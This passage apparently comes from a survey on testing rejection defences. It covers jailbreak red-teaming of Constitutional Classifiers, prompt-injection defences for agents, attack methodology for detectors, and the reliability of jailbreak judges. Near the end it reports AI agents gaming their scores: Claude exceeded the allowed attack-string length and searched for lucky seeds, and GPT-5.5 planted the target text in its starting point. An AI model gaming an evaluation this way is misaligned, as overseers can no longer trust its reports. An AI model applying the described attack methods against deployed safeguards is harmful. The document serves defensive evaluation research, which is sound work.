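Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found more weaknesses when they tested their own version of the earlier design. In 695,000 queries, red-teamers found 13 high-risk attacks, defined as those that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the usual detail. Four got answers to all eight, after an average of 27 hours of work. Many attacks disguised the request or the answer so that neither looked harmful by itself.

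The new system evaluates each answer together with its prompt. A linear probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal values, scores all traffic with almost no extra computation. The system sends the most suspicious 5.5% to a larger classifier and combines the two scores. Because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, the combination did better than either one in tests on past jailbreaks.

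Red-teamers testing the system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* found one high-risk attack and no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts. The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic during December 2025, and the paper reports that it requires roughly 1% extra computation.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on which version of the earlier system is the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the version of the old design that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The improvement in robustness also rests on very few events. At the old system's rate of 13 attacks in 695,000 queries, the expected number in 198,000 is 3.7, and if discoveries were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. An intermediate version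 had also withstood the paid competition without a universal jailbreak, but outside experts later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Evading the classifiers can also make the answers an attacker gets less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions through two jailbreaks that disguise both the request and the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who follows wrong instructions for a chemical process may not discover the mistake until the process fails. But the loss differed between the two jailbreaks, so a better disguise might preserve more of the model's ability.

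UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, has since reported an automated attack that finds universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack triggers many flags during its search, so monitoring across queries is important. Developers can also tighten the thresholds. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic widened the "safety margin" around forbidden content, knowing that this would block more harmless requests.

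### Limiting what an agent can do

Some defences for agents let the model read anything, but they check each action before it takes effect. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, a rule can allow one payment to that supplier and refuse all others. Ordinary program code enforces the rule, so if injected text persuades the model to attempt a forbidden payment, the payment still has to pass the code's check.

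Narisetty, Kore and colleagues re-tested one such defence, Progent, in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026). Progent checks every tool call against a list of rules. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and may loosen them after seeing what the tools return. The adaptive attack targeted this model by disguising the malicious action as a routine step that the user had already approved. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The table shows how often the attacker's action succeeded, averaged over three runs.

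| Simulated application | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

An informed attacker could use the fixed attack wherever it works better, so the fall from 4.2% to 2.6% does not mean that Progent is stronger against such an attacker. Taking the better of the two attacks for each application gives an average of 4.8%, which is only a lower limit for the best possible attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite disguise also made the agent less likely to obey the injection.

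The workspace results are weak evidence about Progent, since the agent ignored those injections even without a defence. Across the other two applications, Progent cut the fixed attack's success rate from 39% to 6%. The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same tasks with the same settings, so they don't show how much the figures would vary with other tasks. Narisetty and colleagues tried one hand-written adaptive attack, but they didn't try gradient search or attacks that do harm using only permitted actions. They work for a company that is building security tools of this kind.

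In this setting, Progent reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed under the fixed attack from 45% to 27%, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to a language model. A stricter system, CaMeL, did better in its developers' own tests, where it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection succeeded within the threat model the developers had set.

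Action checks don't prevent harms that involve no forbidden action. For example, an injection can still make an agent write a misleading summary. Some tasks also require the agent to act on untrusted text, such as adding a meeting to a calendar when an email proposes one. Several systems ask the user to approve these actions, but people who see many requests may stop reading them.

### Repeated attempts and closed accounts

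If each attempt to defeat a defence succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p = 0.1% and the service closes an account after three tries. One account then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.999³, or about 0.3%. An attacker with 1,000 accounts has 3,000 tries and succeeds with probability 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. On average, the attacker uses about 330 accounts to get the first success. Closing accounts therefore helps only to the extent that new ones are costly or slow to open, for instance because each requires a verified identity.

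The 95% figure assumes that attempts are independent, and it could be too high or too low if they aren't. If a trick has a 0.1% chance of being one that always works, and otherwise never works, trying it 3,000 times is no better than trying it once. If attackers learn from each refusal, their later attempts are more likely to succeed, and the true figure could be above 95%.

Narisetty and colleagues quote figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in which repeated attempts raised an attacker's success rate substantially, but by less than independent attempts would have. In coding tasks, adaptive prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Some scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others, so extra attempts achieved little once attacks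 on the easy ones had succeeded.

The same arithmetic limits how strict a service can be with harmless users. Suppose it closes an account after three flags, and a harmless user sends 1,000 requests. If the filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, each independently, about 1.4% of such users lose their accounts. If it wrongly flags 0.38%, about 73% do. False alarms probably cluster on certain people, such as chemistry teachers, who would then lose their accounts far more often than the average user. A service with a higher false-positive rate would have to review flagged accounts by hand or allow many more flags.

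### How they differ from the broken defences

Most of the broken image detectors relied on a score that an attacker could lower while keeping the wrong label. With CPR, the attacker has to split one perturbation budget between getting a wrong label and avoiding rejection. The image has to cross a decision boundary and then move some distance past it, and adversarial training has already moved the boundaries further from clean images. A certified detector proves, for particular images, that an attacker cannot both get a wrong label and avoid rejection.

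Constitutional Classifiers resemble the broken language filters much more closely, since both are trained models with a threshold. Their better record depends at least partly on conditions in which attackers could not see the parameters, a few leaked answers did not count as failure, and Anthropic could retrain the classifiers when someone found a weakness. These tests give no evidence that the classifiers would withstand an attacker with white-box access, or stop someone who needs only one answer.

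With action checks, fooling a model is no longer enough, because the attacker's action must also pass the check. Progent loses part of this advantage because it lets a language model loosen the rules after reading untrusted text. Basing the rules only on the user's request would avoid that weakness, but the system would refuse more of the tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads.

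## How should a rejection defence be attacked before it is called robust?

A developer should hold the defence and its threshold fixed, attack the classifier and the detector together, and keep improving the attack until further work no longer lowers the robust accuracy. Random testing cannot replace this, because an attacker searches for the rare inputs that random tests usually miss. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion, which would pass a million random tests about 99.9% of the time.

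Much of the practical advice comes from that guide's checklist and from the themes Tramèr and colleagues drew from their thirteen attacks. Following either mechanically would be a mistake. The guide warns that a useless defence could satisfy every item on the checklist, and that some of the strongest defences, including adversarial training, fail some items.

### State the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget

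No experiment can refute a claim of robustness unless the developer states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. An attacker facing a rejection defence usually wants the model to mislabel an input and the detector to accept it. Some services must also consider attackers who want harmless inputs to be rejected. For a malware scanner, the only mistake that matters may be classifying a malicious program as harmless.

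The guide recommends assuming that the attacker knows everything about how the defence works, as cryptographers do. The defender may still keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. New random noise generated for each input meets this standard, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A detector's parameters are also a poor secret, since replacing them means training a new detector.

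The budget should limit what the attacker can change, not which algorithm the attacker uses. Hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. For text, the developer can limit the number of queries or the amount of computation instead.

It also helps to decide in advance what each result would mean. Narisetty and colleagues wrote a protocol that does this for defences that check an agent's actions. It specifies the test cases (629 attacks from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks), the measurements and four kinds of attack, including automated search. If the attacks almost never succeed, that would be evidence that action checks are stronger than earlier defences. If they succeed often, the field is repeating its mistake. The test requires a strong, optimised attack, and the single hand-written attack in their first run did not meet that condition.

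### Freeze the defence and its threshold

Before attacking the defence, the developer should set its rejection threshold on harmless inputs, at a false-positive rate that users would tolerate, and save the exact code, parameters and threshold.

Adjusting the threshold after an attack has run can produce an impressive but meaningless result. Suppose a detector rejects scores above 3, and an attack stops as soon as an image's score falls to 2.9. If the developer then lowers the threshold to 2.8, the detector rejects all of those images. But the attack stopped at 2.9 only because that was low enough to pass, and it might have reached 1 if it had continued.

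### Attack the whole system, starting simply

Before attacking the defence, the developer should run the attack on the same classifier without its detector. An ordinary classifier should fail on nearly every image. If it does not, the attack itself is faulty.

The next target is the complete system, including any step that alters the input before classification. Tramèr and colleagues advise staying as close as possible to plain gradient descent and adding complications only when a simpler attack fails, because a simple attack's failure is easier to diagnose. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those the defences' developers had tried. A complicated defence may depend on only one or two of its parts, and an attack on those parts alone can be simpler and stronger.

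The choice of loss matters most for detectors. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences, five of them detectors, and classified changing the attack's objective as important for all five detectors but only one of the other eight defences. They also classified four of the detectors, but only one other defence, as illustrating the problem of an inconsistent loss.

A developer can test for this by asking whether a perfect search would necessarily break the system. Suppose the detector accepts an input when its score s is at least t. One consistent loss to minimise is

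max( Z(x′)_y − Z(x′)ⱼ , t − s(x′) )

where Z(x′)_y is the logit of the correct class and Z(x′)ⱼ is the largest of the other logits. The loss is below zero only if a wrong class is ahead and the detector accepts the input. If the correct class leads by 2 and the score is 0.5 too low, the loss is 2, so the attack works on the label first. The two terms may need rescaling if one is typically much larger than the other. If the detector uses a different score for each class, s must be the score for the class that the classifier chooses.

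Trying each wrong class as a target in turn is also worthwhile, because it sometimes works better than pushing the image away from the correct class. The guide suggests at least ten random starting points per image.

If the defence includes adversarial training, the attack used in training has to be strong as well. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combining adversarial training with another technique were less robust than adversarial training alone, as had happened with thermometer encoding.

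### Find out why each attack failed

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned six common faults in gradient-based attacks into automatic checks:

| Fault | Sign | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it | Use a smooth approximation for the gradient |
| Unstable gradient | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 points very close to the image | Average the loss over many random copies |
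| Discarded success | The search finds a successful image but returns a later one that fails | Return the best image found |
| Search stopped too early | The best loss is still falling noticeably in the last ten steps | Take more or larger steps |
| Part of the defence ignored | The image fools the model used in the search but not the real system | Include the missing part in the attack |
| Search stuck | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

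The check for whether an attack stopped too early divides the recent drop in loss by the total drop. If the best loss fell from 10 to 2 over the whole search, and from 2.4 to 2 in the last ten steps, the recent share is 0.4 out of 8, or 5%. Pintor and colleagues treat a search as unfinished if this share is 1% or more.

Researchers found that the four most widely used Python attack libraries all had versions of projected gradient descent that discarded some successful attacks. Against one published defence, this fault alone hid successful attacks on 23% of the test images.

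Pintor and colleagues recommend checking the gradients on about ten images before running the full attack, since a fault there would waste the run. The next three checks come after the run. If these reveal no fault and the attack still fails, the developer should try it with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Pintor and colleagues could not automate repairs for the last two faults, because someone has to understand the defence and design a new loss.

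Pintor and colleagues' tests included two detectors. On part of Hu, Yu and colleagues' detector, robust accuracy was 77% under the original attack and 1% under a longer search with properly scaled steps. The other detector, Deep Neural Rejection, has an extra class for attacks, and the original attack sometimes got trapped in that class. A new attack that avoided the class reduced robust accuracy from 75% to 3%. Pintor and colleagues also ran two automated attacks that differ only in their loss. The first left 3% accuracy on Hu, Yu and colleagues' detector and the second left 68%, so the defence would have looked strong to a developer who had run only the second attack.

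An attack that triggers none of these checks may still be weak, just as a program that passes its tests may still contain bugs.

### Try attacks without gradients

Attacks that use only the system's outputs can get around gradient masking. Some estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the confidence scores change. Others need only the final label or refusal, and move along the border between inputs that succeed and inputs that fail. They are slow, and more than 100,000 queries per image is not unusual.

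The developer can also attack a similar model and try the resulting images on the defended one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends using a model as close to the defended one as possible, such as the same network without the defence. It also recommends attacks that aim for high confidence in the wrong label. Random search is a cruder method, for which the paper suggests trying at least 10,000 random changes per image.

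Black-box attacks also test the gradient-based attack, which should do at least as well on almost every image. If the gradient-based attack fails on an image where a black-box attack succeeds, something is probably hiding the gradient.

Randomised defences are harder to test because current gradient-free attacks do badly against them. The developer should first hold the random numbers constant and confirm that the attack succeeds, then gradually restore the randomness while averaging over it. For language filters, it is better to start with automated search and human attackers.

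### Keep the best attack on each input

A table with one accuracy figure per attack overstates robustness, because a real attacker can use a different attack on each input. The robust accuracy should be

average over x of [ minimum over a of c(a(x)) ]

where a(x) is the result of attack a on input x, and c is 0 if the system accepts that result and labels it wrongly, and 1 otherwise. An input that the system mislabels or refuses before any attack also counts as 0.

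Suppose two attacks each succeed on 40 of 100 images, with 10 images in common. Either attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but together they succeed on 70 images, so robust accuracy is at most 30%.

If a defence is randomised, some of the inputs saved as the best of many attempts may have succeeded only by chance. The developer should rerun each saved input with fresh randomness and report how often the attack succeeds.

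If the developer then changes anything that affects the system's decisions, the test has to start again. The saved inputs are a quick first check of the new version, but they are now a static attack. Carlini needed a new attack for each of the four versions of Sabre.

### Signs of a weak attack

Several results are impossible if the attack is working properly:

- The success rate should never fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows.
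- An attack of many steps should beat an attack of one step.
- Doubling the number of steps should make no difference by the end. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, white-box attacks usually settle within 100 to 1,000 steps, though one defence needed a million.
- With no limit on the change, the attack should always succeed.

The last rule also applies to detectors that accept most harmless images. An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace a picture of a cat with an ordinary picture of a dog, which the detector will usually accept and the classifier will label "dog". A search that cannot find any such image is therefore faulty.

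Pintor and colleagues ran this check on six published image classifiers, using ten images for each. The unlimited attack failed on at least two of the ten images for every model, and on all ten for one model. They call all six evaluations unreliable. The failures show that the search can get stuck, but not how far the published accuracy is from the true accuracy.

An adaptive attack should also succeed at least as often as a static one. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a new defence for agents, reports an exception among the older defences it compares with its own. Against a filter called StackOne Defender, a static attack succeeded 23.1% of the time and the adaptive version only 12.3%. *APEX* attributes the drop to the filter rejecting more of the agent's work under the adaptive attack, including legitimate tasks. An attacker would have kept the static version wherever it worked, so the filter's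 attack success rate is at least 23.1%.

### Planting a weakness

An attack can pass all these checks and still miss adversarial examples at the budget that matters. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and two colleagues test for this by building a copy of the defence with a known weakness and checking whether the attack finds it.

For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

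1. Sample many random changes well inside the budget, and at least one exactly at its edge.
2. Run all of these images through the defended network, up to its last layer.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one that has only two classes, "inside" and "edge", and train it until it separates them perfectly. If it cannot, skip the image.
4. Attack the new classifier, starting from the original image, with the same attack that the developer used on the defence.

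The original image belongs to the "inside" class, so every "edge" image is an adversarial example within the budget. The attack passes if it finds one for at least 95% of the test images. Random guessing with the same number of queries is the baseline, because passing means little if guessing works as well. More "inside" images make the test harder, and more "edge" images make it easier. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds.

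A detector needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector accepts all the planted images, so the attack has to find an input that gets the wrong label and is accepted by the detector. But a detector built for the original task may reject almost nothing in the test, and then an attack that ignores the detector can pass. The inverted version therefore plants images that the detector rejects, and the attack has to find one of them. An attack has to pass both versions, which is difficult unless it takes the detector into account.

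Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed, including all three evaluations of detectors. Yang and colleagues had reported 99% robust accuracy for their detector, using an attack that targeted only the classifier. That attack scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues then wrote an attack that also made the network's internal values for the image resemble those for a harmless image. The new attack scored 99% and reduced the detector's robust accuracy to below 12%. Another developer's attack found the planted weakness in only 4% of cases because part of the network kept adjusting itself during the attack. Correcting this and searching for longer reduced robust accuracy from 60% to 1% or less.

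The test missed the flaws in two evaluations. In one, the attack moved images away from the label the model had predicted instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The planted classifier makes no mistakes on the original images, so the test did not reveal this flaw. In the other, the test was too easy because random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

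A low score on the test can also be a reason to keep attacking a defence that is already broken. Bryniarski and colleagues' attack broke the honeypot detector but did not pass the test, so a stronger attack may exist.

The method requires a distance budget and a last layer that the tester can replace, so it does not transfer directly to jailbreaks. A simpler version that does transfer is to run the new attack on a defence that others have already broken. If the attack fails there, its failure against the new defence is little evidence that the new defence is robust.

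### An adaptive test that added little

*APEX* also shows the choice an author faces when an adaptive attack turns out to be weak. The defence turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions and checks each of the agent's actions against it. In static tests on six benchmarks, no attack succeeded on five and 0.56% succeeded on the sixth. Adaptive attacks on parts of five benchmarks never succeeded.

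On the sixth benchmark, AgentDojo, the researchers tried *AutoDojo* (2026), an automated method that rewrites injections in response to feedback. It barely improved on the static attack, so they left the result out, explaining in an appendix that it added "little additional attack pressure". They also wrote that a broader test would need other attack strategies.

Saying so was better than presenting an easy pass as evidence of robustness. But it leaves one fixed attack as the only support for APEX's 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo, and eight older defences also held that attack below 2%. The APEX paper could have reported the weak result with a warning, looked for a stronger attack, or put a more easily misled model behind the defence. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, *AutoDojo* restored the attack's success against four of the five defences that had nearly stopped the static attack, all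 except Progent.

The adaptive attacks that *APEX* reports could have been stronger. On one benchmark, the attacking model could revise an injection at most four times, whereas Nasr and colleagues' search typically needed more than 20 queries to get past a filter. The rule for selecting injections also didn't match the attacker's goal. It ranked them first by whether the agent still completed the user's task and only then by whether the attack worked, so a failed injection that left the task intact ranked above a successful one that disrupted it.

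We can judge the strength of the adaptive attack on APEX by its results against MELON, an older defence in the same comparison. It succeeded against MELON 29.5% of the time, whereas Nasr and colleagues reached 95% once their attacker knew MELON's design. The two tests used different models and tasks, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the attack on APEX was far from the best available.

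### How much can be automated?

The first widely used automated test was AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines four attacks: two versions of projected gradient descent with different losses, one attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and one that uses no gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. Its settings are fixed, so a developer cannot weaken the test by choosing them badly. In the original tests on more than 50 defended models, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the developers had reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points (summarised in Talluri, *AUTO-ART*, 2026).

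AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every defence, so it automates a strong standard test but not an adaptive one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in the same year that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". No single approach would have worked on all thirteen defences they studied, and even the most common of the six themes they identified applied to only seven.

The question is worth asking again because language models can read a defence's code and write an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents 75 implementations of image defences to attack. Of these, 24 came from a self-study course that presents real defences in clean, simple code, and the other 51 were the code that researchers had released. An agent succeeded if it cut a defence's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean images.

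| AI system | Course exercises | Real code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The first two rows are from the March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench*, in which the best result on real code was 21%. The other two are from the later conference version.

Many of the failures came from trouble running the defence's code rather than from attacking it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 of the 51 real implementations. In 20 of those cases it never got the defence running in a usable form, in nine it could not obtain a gradient, and in another nine a single step along the gradient achieved nothing. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow software library. Such problems are much smaller when a developer gives the agent working code.

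The highest achievable score is also unknown. The collection includes adversarial training, and the best adversarially trained models keep more than half of their clean accuracy under every known attack, so even a perfect agent might not reach 100%. All four results date from 2025 and are probably well below what current agents can do.

*Claudini* (2026) used newer agents, usually Claude Opus 4.6, to develop attack algorithms for language models. An agent received the code and results of 33 existing algorithms, then wrote and tested new ones over about 100 rounds. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open filter from OpenAI that judges whether a text breaks a safety policy. The best existing algorithm got the filter to pass 47.5% of 40 harmful requests that the agent had not seen during development. The agent's algorithms from two separate runs reached 75% and 80%.

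The agents also developed algorithms on three unrelated models, using random token strings as targets. The best algorithm succeeded every time in prompt injection tests on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks. The best earlier algorithm succeeded 82% of the time, even after automatic tuning.

All these attacks need white-box access because they use the target model's gradients. They can't be used directly against a commercial filter whose parameters are secret, but developers can use them to test their own filters. In the filter test, an attack counted as successful if the filter passed the request, whether or not a protected model would then have given a harmful answer.

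*Claudini* argues that attacks written by agents should now be the minimum that any new defence must withstand. Its results support this for defences where the right loss is already known. But the researchers gave the agents a loss to minimise, and most of the progress came from recombining and tuning existing methods. With image detectors, the harder part has often been finding a loss that captures both getting the wrong label and being accepted by the detector. *AutoDojo* and *AutoAdvExBench* suggest that agents can do some of this too, but nobody has shown that they can do it reliably enough to replace an expert.

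Agents also need supervision because they sometimes improve the score without improving the attack. Late in one run, Claude used a longer attack string than the rules allowed and searched for lucky random seeds. Its score during development improved greatly, but its results on unseen targets did not. GPT-5.5 put the target text into the attack's starting point, and the researchers had to tell it to stop. A developer who uses an agent should therefore fix the attacker's budget in code the agent cannot change, and test the finished attack on inputs the agent has never seen.

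## What should a robustness claim say, and who should check it?

Developers who claim robustness should report which attacks they tried, what the attacker knew and what resources the attacker had, where the threshold was set, how much worse the defence makes the system for ordinary users, and how they decided whether an attack had succeeded. A single percentage leaves out almost all of this. People who did not build the defence should then try to refute the claim.

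### Rates and curves

Many papers summarise a detector by its area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random attack gets a more suspicious score than a random harmless input. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. Suppose detector A ranks 90% of attacks as more suspicious than every harmless input, and the other 10% as less suspicious than all of them. Detector B ranks every attack as more suspicious than 90% of harmless inputs but less suspicious than the remaining 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.90, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, A catches 90% of attacks and B catches none. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the true-positive rate at 1% false positives, which shows this difference, though they would prefer the whole curve of true positives against false positives.

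When the attacker has a perturbation budget ε, the main number reported should be robust accuracy with detection. This measure doesn't penalize refusals of slightly altered inputs, so Chen and colleagues recommend a curve showing the system's success rate for each α between 0 and 1. The system succeeds on an image only if it correctly labels every version altered by up to αε, and either correctly labels or refuses every version altered by more than that, up to ε. At α = 0 the success rate is robust accuracy with detection, and at α = 1 it is ordinary robust accuracy, where every refusal is an error.

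On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, CCAT falls from 75.5% at α = 0 to 0.6% at α = 0.05, while Chen and colleagues' own method, adversarial training with CPR, falls only from 90.4% to 90.3%.

The curve also gives the total robust loss for any refusal penalty ℓ(r) that falls from 1 at r = 0 to 0 at r = ε. If s(α) is the error rate at α, the loss is

−∫ s(α) dℓ(αε), with α running from 0 to 1

If the penalty falls in a straight line, the loss is the unweighted average of s. For example, an error rate of 10% up to α = 0.5 and 50% beyond it gives a loss of 30%. With the steeper penalty (1 − r/ε)², the first half of the curve gets three quarters of the weight, and the loss is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20%.

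### The attacker's effort and the cost to users

Text has no agreed perturbation budget, so a claim about a language model filter should state how many queries, how much computation and how many hours of human work the attacker was allowed. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on evaluating language models, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call for attempt budgets to be fixed before testing. Otherwise a developer can choose a limit that makes the attack look weak after seeing the results. Nasr and colleagues criticise testing language model defences with generic attacks and relatively low computational budgets.

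A robustness claim should report the defence's false-positive rate on real traffic, the share of ordinary tasks that users can still complete, and any delay and computation the defence adds. In tests on Google's Gemini models, *0%, 45%, or 99%* found that the setup with the lowest attack success rate refused between 74% and 100% of comparable harmless requests.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) recommends plotting such measures against each other, for instance accuracy against robustness. A defence is clearly inferior if another does better on one measure and no worse on the other. If one defence is more accurate and the other more robust, the choice depends on the application.

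### What zero successes mean

Suppose testers make 720 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt had a probability p of success, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)⁷²⁰, which equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.42%

The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 0.4%. When no attempt succeeds, this bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts. A rate of 0.42% can still be dangerous, because an attacker making 1,000 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success.

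The attempts also have to be independent. If the testers sent 72 prompts ten times each, and every prompt gave the same result each time, only 72 of the attempts count as independent. The upper bound is then about 4%.

Even if the attempts are independent, the bound covers only attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. An adaptive attacker looks for inputs that the test missed. In Nasr and colleagues' tests with Gemini-2.5 Pro, a fixed attack never got past the PIGuard filter, but their adaptive search succeeded 71% of the time. Repeating the fixed attack thousands of times would have tightened the bound without revealing this weakness. A developer should therefore write "0 of 720 attempts with this attack, 95% upper bound 0.4%" instead of "0%". Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical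 tests to compare results.

### One claim, rewritten

Consider the claim "This detector catches 98.5% of adversarial examples." The figure is a real one, from Carlini and Wagner's test of the detector by Grosse and colleagues. Their other results support a much narrower claim:

On MNIST, the detector caught 98.5% of the images that Carlini and Wagner's attack produced against the unprotected classifier. When they aimed the same attack at the protected classifier, it succeeded every time, and the average L2 change grew only from 2.05 to 2.26. On CIFAR-10, catching 70% of attacks meant rejecting 40% of harmless images.

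The 98.5% now applies only to an attacker who does not know about the detector. A developer should also give the false-positive rate on MNIST, the number of test images and the settings of the attack.

### Who decides whether a jailbreak worked

Researchers usually rely on an automated judge, a model that labels each answer harmful or harmless. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) compared such judges with people in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They picked 100 requests at random from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and ran five common attacks on four open models. They used the judge StrongREJECT to select answers that looked harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful.

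The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time. HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of one model's answers to plain requests and on 58% of another's. JailJudge's AUROC on one model ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so a different threshold would not have helped much. Combining judges didn't solve the problem either, because on some requests almost all of them were wrong.

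The judge's errors can change which attack looks strongest. The best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request, which gives the judge many chances to wrongly flag an answer as harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful).

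The study probably makes judges look worse than they are in ordinary use, because StrongREJECT had already removed most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The paper is also inconsistent about how many of the labelled answers were harmful: it reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers, but gives the percentages as 78% and 22%, which is the wrong way round for those counts. The counts are more likely to be right, because the paper says that higher ratings were rarer. If so, only 22% of the answers that StrongREJECT flagged were harmful.

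Judges did better in other studies. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found that GPT-4o agreed with human raters on 103 of 132 clear cases and Llama-Guard on 102, even though it deliberately included many answers on which judges disagreed. The raters found another 108 answers too ambiguous to use.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on 596 human-labelled answers. HarmBench's classifier was right 90% of the time and caught 97% of the harmful answers. Three small chat models, prompted to act as judges, caught only 6%, 17% and 65%. When Gao put a refusal sentence in front of the unchanged harmful text, the chat models reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct "harmful" verdicts. The classifier almost never reversed its verdicts, but a white-box attack fooled it in 21 of 30 cases. Gao didn't tune the chat models' prompts, so better prompts or larger models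 might do better.

A judge that misses harmful answers makes a defence look stronger than it is. Suppose a judge catches only 17% of real successes and reports none in 720 attempts. The upper bound on the success rate it would report is about 0.42%, but dividing by 0.17 to account for the misses raises the bound on the true rate to about 2.4%. Multiplying a reported rate by the judge's precision corrects only for false alarms, so researchers also need to divide by its recall, the share of harmful answers it catches. With a precision of 94% and a recall of 17.4%, a reported success rate of 5% implies a true rate of about 27%.

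Both figures vary with the attack and the model, and precision also depends on how common harmful answers are. Gao therefore recommends that, for each paper, researchers measure both on a human-labelled sample of their own data and run at least one attack on the judge.

### How much of the refusing is the filter's work

When a protected language model refuses a request, either the filter has blocked the prompt or the model itself has declined. *0%, 45%, or 99%* counts the two separately. A blocked prompt never reaches the model, and the user gets a fixed refusal message. The researchers could therefore count blocks by searching for that exact message, and use a judge to count refusals among the model's own answers.

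In one test, WildGuard, a filter that reads only text, screened requests to two open models that also accept images. The harmful requests were disguised in one of two ways, with 100 prompts for each combination of model and disguise. The filter's share of refusals is the number of prompts it blocked divided by the total number of refusals.

| What the filter read | Filter blocks per 100 prompts | Model refusals per 100 prompts | Filter's share |
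|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The case in the last row can easily happen in a test, because some benchmarks store the plain request next to the disguised one, but not in real use, where the filter would never receive the plain request.

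A filter's share of refusals can overstate the harm it prevents, because the model might have refused the blocked prompts anyway. In one combination, the filter blocked 28 of 100 disguised requests, but attack success fell only from 57% to 48%. Across all four combinations, the filter reduced attack success by 9 to 20 percentage points when it read the disguised request, and by 38 to 59 points when it read the plain one. A developer should report the filter's blocks, the model's own refusals and the attack success rate without the filter.

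Total refusals can also hide a useless filter, because the model refuses some requests by itself. When the harmful request was in an image, one model with a text filter refused 91 of 100 requests, though the filter blocked none of them. With a filter that also reads images, all 100 were refused, and the filter blocked 99. On a model that refused less by itself, the image-reading filter cut attack success from 60% to 2%, while two text filters left it at 59% and 61%. These tests used small models and few filters, so the percentages may be very different for other systems.

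### Who should check

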